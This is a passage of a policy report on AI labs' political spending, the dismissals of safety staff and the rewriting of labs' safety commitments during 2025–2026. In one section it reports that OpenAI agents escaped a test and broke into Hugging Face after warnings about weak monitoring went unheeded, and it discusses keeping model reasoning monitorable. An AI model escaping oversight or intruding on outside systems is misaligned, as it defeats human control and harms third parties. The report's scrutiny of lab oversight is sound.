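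After the Bores race, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

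The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First did little better with Republicans. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

Opposition to data centers helped Democrats take control of Congress, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026). Crypto and AI super PACs backed the losing side in nine of twelve competitive races, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). But that count mainly reflects crypto's spending, which made up about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). A super PAC that backs candidates in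 safe seats will have a good record whatever it spends, so victories there are no evidence of influence on voters, though the spending may still earn some goodwill from the winners.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Gizmodo reported that his own largest contributions the year before were about $7,000 each, so Brockman was unusual among OpenAI's executives.

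### From the May meeting to the June statement

In February 2026 Brockman told Wired that his political donations served OpenAI's founding mission, which made it harder to treat them as private. He had also given $25 million to President Trump's super PAC in 2025, according to Obsolete. OpenAI employees criticized the donation to Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

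In May, Wired reported that marketing agencies were offering influencers up to $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's warnings about Chinese technology. That month, OpenAI employees met Lehane and pressed him to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. One employee told Transformer about the meeting, which the publication describes as tense. Staff had also complained about OpenAI's own policy positions, including its support for the Illinois liability bill.

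*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon gave employees a preview of a public statement on June 1. OpenAI published it that day as *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans' involvement was personal. It said it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also criticized astroturfing, the practice of passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous public one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous X accounts.

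The statement pleased some of the staff who had asked for it. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy OpenAI had published it and that he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff. His comment suggests that employees thought the super PAC had confused Congress about what OpenAI wanted.

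### The evidence against the statement

OpenAI did not mention Lehane's part in setting up the group. Transformer reported that he had advised on its creation, and that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Vlasto to help lead it. When asked, neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that he had picked Vlasto.

Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI. On May 3 he wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt.

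Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, replied that neither the group nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. She said Lehane was consulted when the super PAC was starting and has no current involvement.

Nobody has produced evidence of a payment from OpenAI, so the denials about money stand. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. But if Leamer, who runs part of the network, thinks of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, a congressional aide is likely to do so too. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that people there saw Leading the Future as "the real voice of OpenAI". He said congressional offices routinely told his colleagues what OpenAI wanted and then described the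 super PAC's position. Teddy Schleifer, a New York Times reporter, pointed out that a company can disown an executive's personal gift when it causes embarrassment and take credit for it when it helps.

However, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave twice as much as the Brockmans, and their opposition to state laws fits Leading the Future's record better than OpenAI's later positions do. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, wrote that the super PAC and the company's global affairs team held "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

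Leading the Future and Build American AI then moved closer to OpenAI's position. Build American AI backed Illinois's SB 315 soon after OpenAI did, but only once the bill had passed. OpenAI may have influenced that change, or the group's leaders may have stopped fighting a law they could not prevent.

Leading the Future's campaigns are good evidence of what two of OpenAI's leaders wanted in 2025, when Brockman committed the money and Lehane helped design the group, but they are not the company's position in the way that a signed letter to a governor is. By October 2026 the spending was far from OpenAI's public position. Brockman had signed President Trump's voluntary safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf, Rozen reported, while Leading the Future was supporting Andy Barr, a Kentucky Senate candidate who wanted Congress to block state AI laws. The override account predicts such spending, but the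 episode also fits the competition account, in which top executives decide, because the largest decision was Brockman's and he runs the company rather than its lobbying.

### What the staff won

It emerged in July that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed to counter Leading the Future. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of it. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Wolfe, who had welcomed the June statement, gave $5,000. Employees also gave about $220,000 directly to three candidates: Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that the workers' giving aligned with that of Anthropic,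 a direct competitor.

The table compares the three groups.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from a lab | None, according to OpenAI | $40 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit, not for elections | None reported |
| Money from lab executives and staff | $25 million from the Brockmans | Over $2.2 million from Amodei and five colleagues | Over $215,000 from seven OpenAI employees |
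| Receipts by June 30, 2026 | $75.8 million, main super PAC only | Over $80 million by its own account | About $742,000 |
| Spending on the Bores race | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him | Not reported |

The figure for Public First's receipts comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and predates Anthropic's second gift. The employees' $215,000 was less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans had given. The employees' gifts mattered mainly as testimony, because the donors included people whose job is to study the risks. Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, the nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed, thought the gifts reflected well on OpenAI because they showed that employees felt free to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

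The employees may also have won something larger than the statement, the cancellation of Brockman's second $25 million donation. About ten days after OpenAI published the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the money never arrived. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, while Lovely's account, which draws on internal messages, credits the employees.

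That is plausible, since Brockman gave the effect on colleagues as a reason for his regret. But Leading the Future had expected the money by the end of March, so the couple were already late before the May meeting. Withholding the money also did little to stop the group, which finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

The staff did not win the return of the first $25 million, or a public call from OpenAI for Leading the Future to drop its campaign against Bores, who lost about three weeks after the statement. OpenAI set no limit on what its executives may give. It promised to be transparent about any change in its own approach to political donations, but that promise did not cover Brockman. His decision to stop giving became public only when the New York Times obtained his message at the end of September.

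## Resignations, dismissals and limits on what safety staff may say

The OpenAI employees who gave money to oppose Leading the Future kept their jobs. Other safety researchers have resigned from OpenAI and its rivals, and OpenAI has fired several. If government affairs teams are overriding safety teams, some of the people who leave will probably say so. A few have, but most have blamed top executives, commercial pressure or the race between labs.

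### Who left and whom they blamed

The best-known wave of departures was at OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike resigned that May as co-head of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI more capable than any human. He blamed the company's leaders, with whom he had disagreed about priorities, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of future, highly capable AI remained by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

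Kokotajlo also made the most direct accusation against lobbyists. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had a growing say in what they could publish. He left in April, four months before Chris Lehane took over global policy, so anything he saw himself began before Lehane's appointment. Goldman's article contains no example of a paper that communications or lobbying staff stopped, and Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had resigned.

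He complained that OpenAI, in opposing SB 1047, had abandoned something like the extension account. As he remembered it, people at OpenAI and other labs planned in 2022 to evaluate long-term risks, get voluntary commitments on how to respond to dangerous capabilities, and offer the results as a template for law. He called the company's opposition, in some sense, "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022".

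A former employee who asked for anonymity told Lapowsky that Lehane's growing influence had contributed to some safety-focused colleagues' decisions to leave. OpenAI would not comment on individual departures. The Decoder (2024), summarizing a Vox investigation, linked at least seven departures to a loss of trust in Sam Altman. Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team, and that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" about the risks crucial.

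People who left Anthropic have not publicly blamed its lobbyists either. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, wrote in February 2026 that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not say what had happened. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was much clearer when he quit that September. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, which is the complaint the competition account predicts.

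The table gives each person's reason, as far as possible in their own words.

| Person | Role | Left | Stated reason | Blamed lobbying or communications staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Researcher, Google | May 2023 | To "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" | No |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | OpenAI was not ready "to handle all that entails", meaning very capable AI | Yes, in an interview that August |
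| Jan Leike | Co-head of superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | No, he blamed leaders |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Limits on publishing "have become too much", and he wanted independence | No |
| Tom Cunningham | Economist, OpenAI | September 2025 | His team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" | Not by name |
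| Mrinank Sharma | Safety researcher, Anthropic | February 2026 | "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" | No |
| Unnamed researcher | OpenAI | February 2026 | "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | Labs were "gambling with our lives" | No |

The case of the researcher who objected to advertising comes from KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

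Far less is public about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Geoffrey Hinton said when he left Google in 2023 that the company had acted very responsibly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish, mainly to keep its lead over competitors, and that the changes included a six-month delay for strategically important papers on generative AI. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, spoke fondly of the company when he left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would back safety research. In September 2025 two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had interfered with their research, which concerned harm to children in virtual reality rather than AI. Meta disputed this.

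### Why resignations are an uneven sample

Public complaints about a lab's lobbying reveal little about how common such views are among its safety staff. Employees who are content with the lobbying have no reason to say so, and unhappy ones may say nothing and stay for the work, the salary or unvested shares.

Some current employees do speak publicly. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced models, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed Coxon's view. Both statements concerned the speed of development, but OpenAI employees have also criticized their own company's lobbying, over SB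 1047 and Leading the Future. This suggests that fear alone doesn't explain why so few people blame lobbyists when they resign.

People who leave also have mixed motives. Goldman's list of departing safety staff includes John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, but Schulman wrote that a lack of support for safety research was not his reason for leaving. He and Leike joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for researchers and benefits when people think OpenAI neglects safety.

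Staff who speak candidly may still blame the wrong person. When a manager turns down a researcher's paper, the researcher often does not know whether a lawyer, a press officer, a lobbyist or the chief executive objected.

### Brundage and the limits on policy research

Miles Brundage worked on policy research, the part of a safety team's work closest to lobbying. A legislator can read a paper arguing that labs need stricter rules while the company is opposing a bill, so government affairs staff have more reason to care about such a paper than about a new method of testing models.

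Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI and led its policy research before he became an adviser to its executives and board. His teams started the company's outside red-teaming program and led work on its first system cards, which describe a new model's risks and tests. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he gave three reasons for resigning but could not say which was most important. He found it hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him because OpenAI had become so prominent and its publications faced review from so many sides. He also wanted to be less biased, and he had done much of what he set out to do.

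This complaint is milder than many summaries suggest. Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. He encouraged others to work there, and he did not say who had reviewed his papers. He wrote the post in his last week at the company, when he had reasons to be tactful. His later attack on Lehane's SB 53 letter was much harsher, but it concerned what OpenAI told a governor rather than what it had stopped him from publishing.

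Brundage's wish to be less biased is a problem for the override account. He wrote that people "are right to question policy ideas coming from industry" because of the money at stake. If so, a lab's policy researchers would struggle to persuade outsiders even if the company published everything they wrote. He concluded that some policy research is better done outside a lab, and that this is true of policy work more often than of technical safety work.

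An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows how concern about government can restrict research without a lobbyist's involvement. In October 2023 Altman objected to a paper co-written by Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, that compared the company's safety approach unfavorably with Anthropic's. The New York Times reported that he considered the paper dangerous for OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. As a director, Toner could publish anyway, but an employee who knew of Altman's reaction might not have tried.

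OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, when he left, and Fortune took this as another sign that the company's focus on safety was shifting. Brundage described a more ordinary reorganization, in which he was handing some projects to the mission alignment team Joshua Achiam was building. AGI Readiness's economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.

### Cunningham and economic research as advocacy

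Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025. That December, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four people familiar with the matter said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham wrote of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Futurism's *Closed Book* changed the phrase to the harsher "propaganda arm".

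Jason Kwon, who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, responded on the company's Slack soon after Cunningham left. He wrote that he did not want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that it should "build solutions" as well as publish research on them. He argued that OpenAI should take responsibility for the outcomes because it was putting AI into the world. OpenAI told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

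Kwon's principle could bias what OpenAI publishes, even though it sounds responsible. If the economists find that AI is removing entry-level accounting jobs, legislators could use that finding immediately to plan retraining or unemployment insurance. A solution from OpenAI might take years, or there might not be one. A team that waits for a solution before publishing will publish good news sooner than bad. Kwon did not say that researchers must wait, so the effect depends on how managers apply his advice.

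The government affairs team has a documented connection to this research. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, defended the economists' "rigorous analysis" to Lapowsky. As evidence that Lehane values research, she credited him with pushing to hire Chatterji, who had been chief economist at the Commerce Department under President Biden. This also means that Lehane, who is in charge of lobbying, helped choose the person who took over the economists, who study jobs, a subject he campaigns on. Nobody has shown that Lehane or his staff reviewed a particular paper.

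Cunningham's case is the strongest evidence that advocacy has shaped research at a frontier lab, but it has limits. His message reached the public through anonymous sources, and he declined to comment to WIRED and Transformer. The team kept publishing on some subjects, including research he co-authored on how people use ChatGPT, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. He now works for METR. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover research on jobs, so the company could hold back economic findings without weakening any promise about dangerous capabilities.

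### The "Right to Warn" letter

Legal agreements also affected what former employees said. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice went back to at least 2019 and became public only after Kokotajlo refused to sign and told Vox about the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the threat to people's shares, and had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. The silence of people who left before then is therefore not evidence that they were satisfied.

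On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Hinton and two other prominent computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to:

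- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and stop withholding earned pay from critics;
- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization;
- support a culture of open criticism in which staff can raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from retaliating against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

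Companies made their biggest changes to the agreements that limited what staff could say. OpenAI released its former staff from theirs and later published its internal policy on raising concerns. Anthropic, which had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause existed. It also set up a way for staff to report violations of the policy anonymously.

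California then turned part of the list into law. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract or a threat to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. The European Union's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

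SB 53 leaves out much of what the letter's signatories wanted. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a policy researcher like Brundage might not qualify. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, but not reports to newspapers or outside evaluators. Other laws might protect those disclosures, but signatories who want to speak publicly still depend mostly on each company's goodwill.

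### OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff

In April 2024, before the letter, OpenAI fired safety staff members Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had angered managers by sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO, the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

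At about the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, which raised the issue of outside contacts again. That July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

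Each received a different explanation. Korbak wrote that the company told him orally, without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said that in his exit call the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which she said the executive had given her access to for recruiting. She said that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked, and that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

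On October 8 the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of an article in The Information about the company's Astra model. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They feared that their dismissals would make colleagues afraid to speak up and give the company a pretext to end its work with METR.

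ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. The company told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader agreed "strongly" with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

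Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. It may have good reasons to keep those details private, but an employer with a weak case would also withhold them. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The announcement answers the fear that OpenAI would drop METR, though the company may redact confidential information from assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. It does not show whether the remaining staff have become more cautious.

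Neither side has suggested that lobbyists were involved. Korbak said the head of safety told him he had lost the company's trust. In his other work, Balesni was helping several labs agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot monitor, in effect helping to negotiate a safety commitment with OpenAI's competitors. The three wrote that he discussed this work with board members and top executives and believed that senior colleagues supported it. If OpenAI dismissed him partly because of his contacts with other labs, management cut short a safety researcher's attempt to create a commitment, without a government affairs team as intermediary. OpenAI's general statement neither confirms this nor rules it out.

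### Warnings that executives set aside

Two days before the dismissals became public, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards in response.

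This is better evidence than most resignations provide, because the reporters saw emails written before anyone knew how the tests would end. The employees had a specific concern, and the executives knew about it and gave a reason for going ahead. The emails cannot establish whether closer monitoring would have prevented the attack.

Their reason was the release schedule, and the reporting mentions no lobbyist. A Chinese summary of the article, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), adds that, according to employees, Brockman and the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. Drew Pusateri, a company spokesman, replied that OpenAI took every report seriously and had channels for raising concerns, but needed to improve faster.

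Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reported similar complaints dating back to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people said staff had told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Staff in both cases described competition or a deadline taking priority, though these warnings were about protecting OpenAI's secrets and the emails in the Times were about monitoring its models.

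Brockman's role also makes it harder to blame a department. He and his wife were among the largest donors to Leading the Future. An employee who saw the company resist regulation and rush its tests might suspect that lobbyists had gained power over the safety team, when the same executive was involved in both.

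## How safety commitments were rewritten as politics changed

Executives such as Brockman also have the final say on the wording of a lab's safety commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten theirs since 2023. Over the same period, the federal government brokered safety promises, dismantled safety rules, and then partly reversed course. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI in January 2025, and on June 2, 2026, he set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a full circle completed in 17 months.

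If the commitments follow politics, labs should have rewritten them around the time of these political shifts. The table lists the main changes beside the political events of the same months.

| Period | Politics | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | Biden administration announces voluntary commitments | Anthropic publishes its RSP and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework |
| September to October 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Anthropic widens the clause that lets it lower its safeguards |
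| January to April 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | OpenAI adds a clause of the same kind |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
| April to July 2026 | Trump sets up voluntary reviews, and Illinois enacts audits | Anthropic makes smaller revisions, some of them stricter |
| August to November 2026 | Trump and six companies sign a safety accord | OpenAI pauses some training and adds reviews, and Anthropic pauses releases |

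Changes to the safety commitments match changes in politics well in the middle of the table but poorly at both ends. Anthropic loosened its policy in October 2024, three weeks before the election that changed the federal government's attitude, and both labs became more cautious in late 2026, while the president was still promising not to restrict them.

### The escape clause in Anthropic's early policies

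Many readers took Anthropic's original promise to pause as binding. But it always had an exception, which Williams and Freund traced through the versions.

In 2023 the exception in Anthropic's policy covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much looser. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, even if that developer was careless rather than malicious.

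In that case, Anthropic also promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. This wrote the extension account into a safety framework, since lobbying for rules became one condition of lowering the company's own safeguards. Anthropic never had to meet that condition. When it rewrote the policy in 2026, it said that the situation had not yet arisen.

Other early changes came from the people who ran the tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company then extended the time between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its third tier of protections, to no longer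 require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It put ASL-3 into effect later that month.

Anthropic justified the May change on technical grounds, arguing that the main danger at that level was many people getting past a model's safeguards and that theft by an insider would add little to it. A skeptic could answer that the company changed the requirement just before it had to meet it. Either way, the pressure came from engineering and deadlines, and no politician was involved.

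### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Much of what the company had promised is now a recommendation for the industry.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
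| Protection against theft by governments | Anthropic's own future standard | Recommendation for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended for the industry, once a model can fit two years of AI progress into one |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
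| Reporting | Reports on particular capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months on overall risk |
| Lobbying | Press the US government to act, if the company lowers its safeguards because of a rival | Report what it did to encourage regulation, if it justifies a high risk by pointing to rivals |

Existing protections stayed in place, but Williams and Freund describe a different starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

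Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrow situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

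The most likely situation falls between these two. If Anthropic has three close rivals and one of them is reckless, it has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. The least careful company at the frontier can therefore release Anthropic from both. The old escape clause allowed the same result, but it required Anthropic to announce an exception and press Washington to act.

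In exchange, Anthropic offered more disclosure. Its Risk Reports must disclose when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous, and must cover some models that only staff use. Williams and Freund found no other frontier company that explains its decisions in such a structured way. They also noted that Anthropic still evaluates itself. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the published version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

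The other addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments", but that it will grade its progress publicly and try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot reach it. According to the announcement of version 3.0, one policy goal was to propose a "regulatory ladder" of rules that become stricter as risks rise. The proposals Anthropic published in July, which would let governments block a seriously dangerous model, fit that description.

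The early results were modest. On April 2, five weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how long it keeps data. A company can launch projects in a few weeks whether or not they later succeed, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones.

### Anthropic's three reasons

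In its announcement, Anthropic blamed the old policy's difficulties on a combination of ambiguous evidence about risk, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements at the higher levels that no company could easily meet alone.

The evidence for the first reason is good, and some of it predates the rewrite. On February 10, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. The old policy made the problem worse, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund pointed out that this gave the company an incentive not to declare it. But ambiguity is a reason to improve the tests, or to be cautious when they are unclear, and does not by itself justify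 dropping a promise to stop.

The requirements at the higher levels were also an obstacle. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the strongest level of protection against theft is not currently possible, whatever a company spends. But Williams and Freund listed promises that Anthropic could have kept without help from its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Neither would have set it back much in the race. The collective action problem explains why Anthropic gave up its most demanding promises, but not why it didn't add more like these.

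Of the three reasons, the political one is the most relevant to the influence of lobbying and the weakest as a description of early 2026. It fits the federal government, which had just ordered an attack on state AI laws, but not the states or Europe. SB 53 had come into force in January, New York had signed the RAISE Act in December, and the EU was months from enforcing its duties for general-purpose models. However, none of these laws required a lab to pause, so Anthropic was right that no government was about to solve its problem.

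Williams and Freund's criticism that Anthropic's own logic called for more advocacy than it had undertaken applies here. Anthropic could reply that it had given $20 million to Public First Action that same month, endorsed SB 53, and opposed the moratorium on state laws. No other frontier lab had done as much for binding rules. But the policy itself now requires less advocacy. The old clause required Anthropic to make the case to the government if it lowered its safeguards. The new one requires it only to report its advocacy, and only when it judges the industry's risk to be high and relies partly on its rivals' behavior to justify going ahead.

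A political climate can also improve, and once it does, it should no longer justify weaker commitments. By the summer of 2026, Illinois had passed mandatory audits and Trump had set up federal reviews. Anthropic's later revisions strengthened oversight in places. Version 3.2, in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. But none of the versions issued that spring restored a duty to pause.

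The Center for AI Safety organized a statement making this complaint on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and The Next Web reported that its organizers cited the dropped commitment to pause. By November 24 the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so it is unlikely that all of them wanted the commitment restored. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the pause in releasing new advanced models, though nobody has shown that the statement prompted it. The pause shows that Anthropic will sometimes stop without a rule requiring it, as the defense of version 3.0 held. The objection to that version still applies, because the company can end the pause without breaking any rule.

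No public evidence suggests that Anthropic's lobbyists wrote the new policy. Karnofsky came from outside the government affairs team, which has no formal role in changing the policy. Politics still influenced the safety commitment through the executives' forecast of what Congress would do.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made a similar change earlier and with less argument. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

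These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old clause in one way, because a rival must already have released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also keep stronger safeguards than the rival, which limits how far it can relax its own. But OpenAI did not promise to press any government for regulation.

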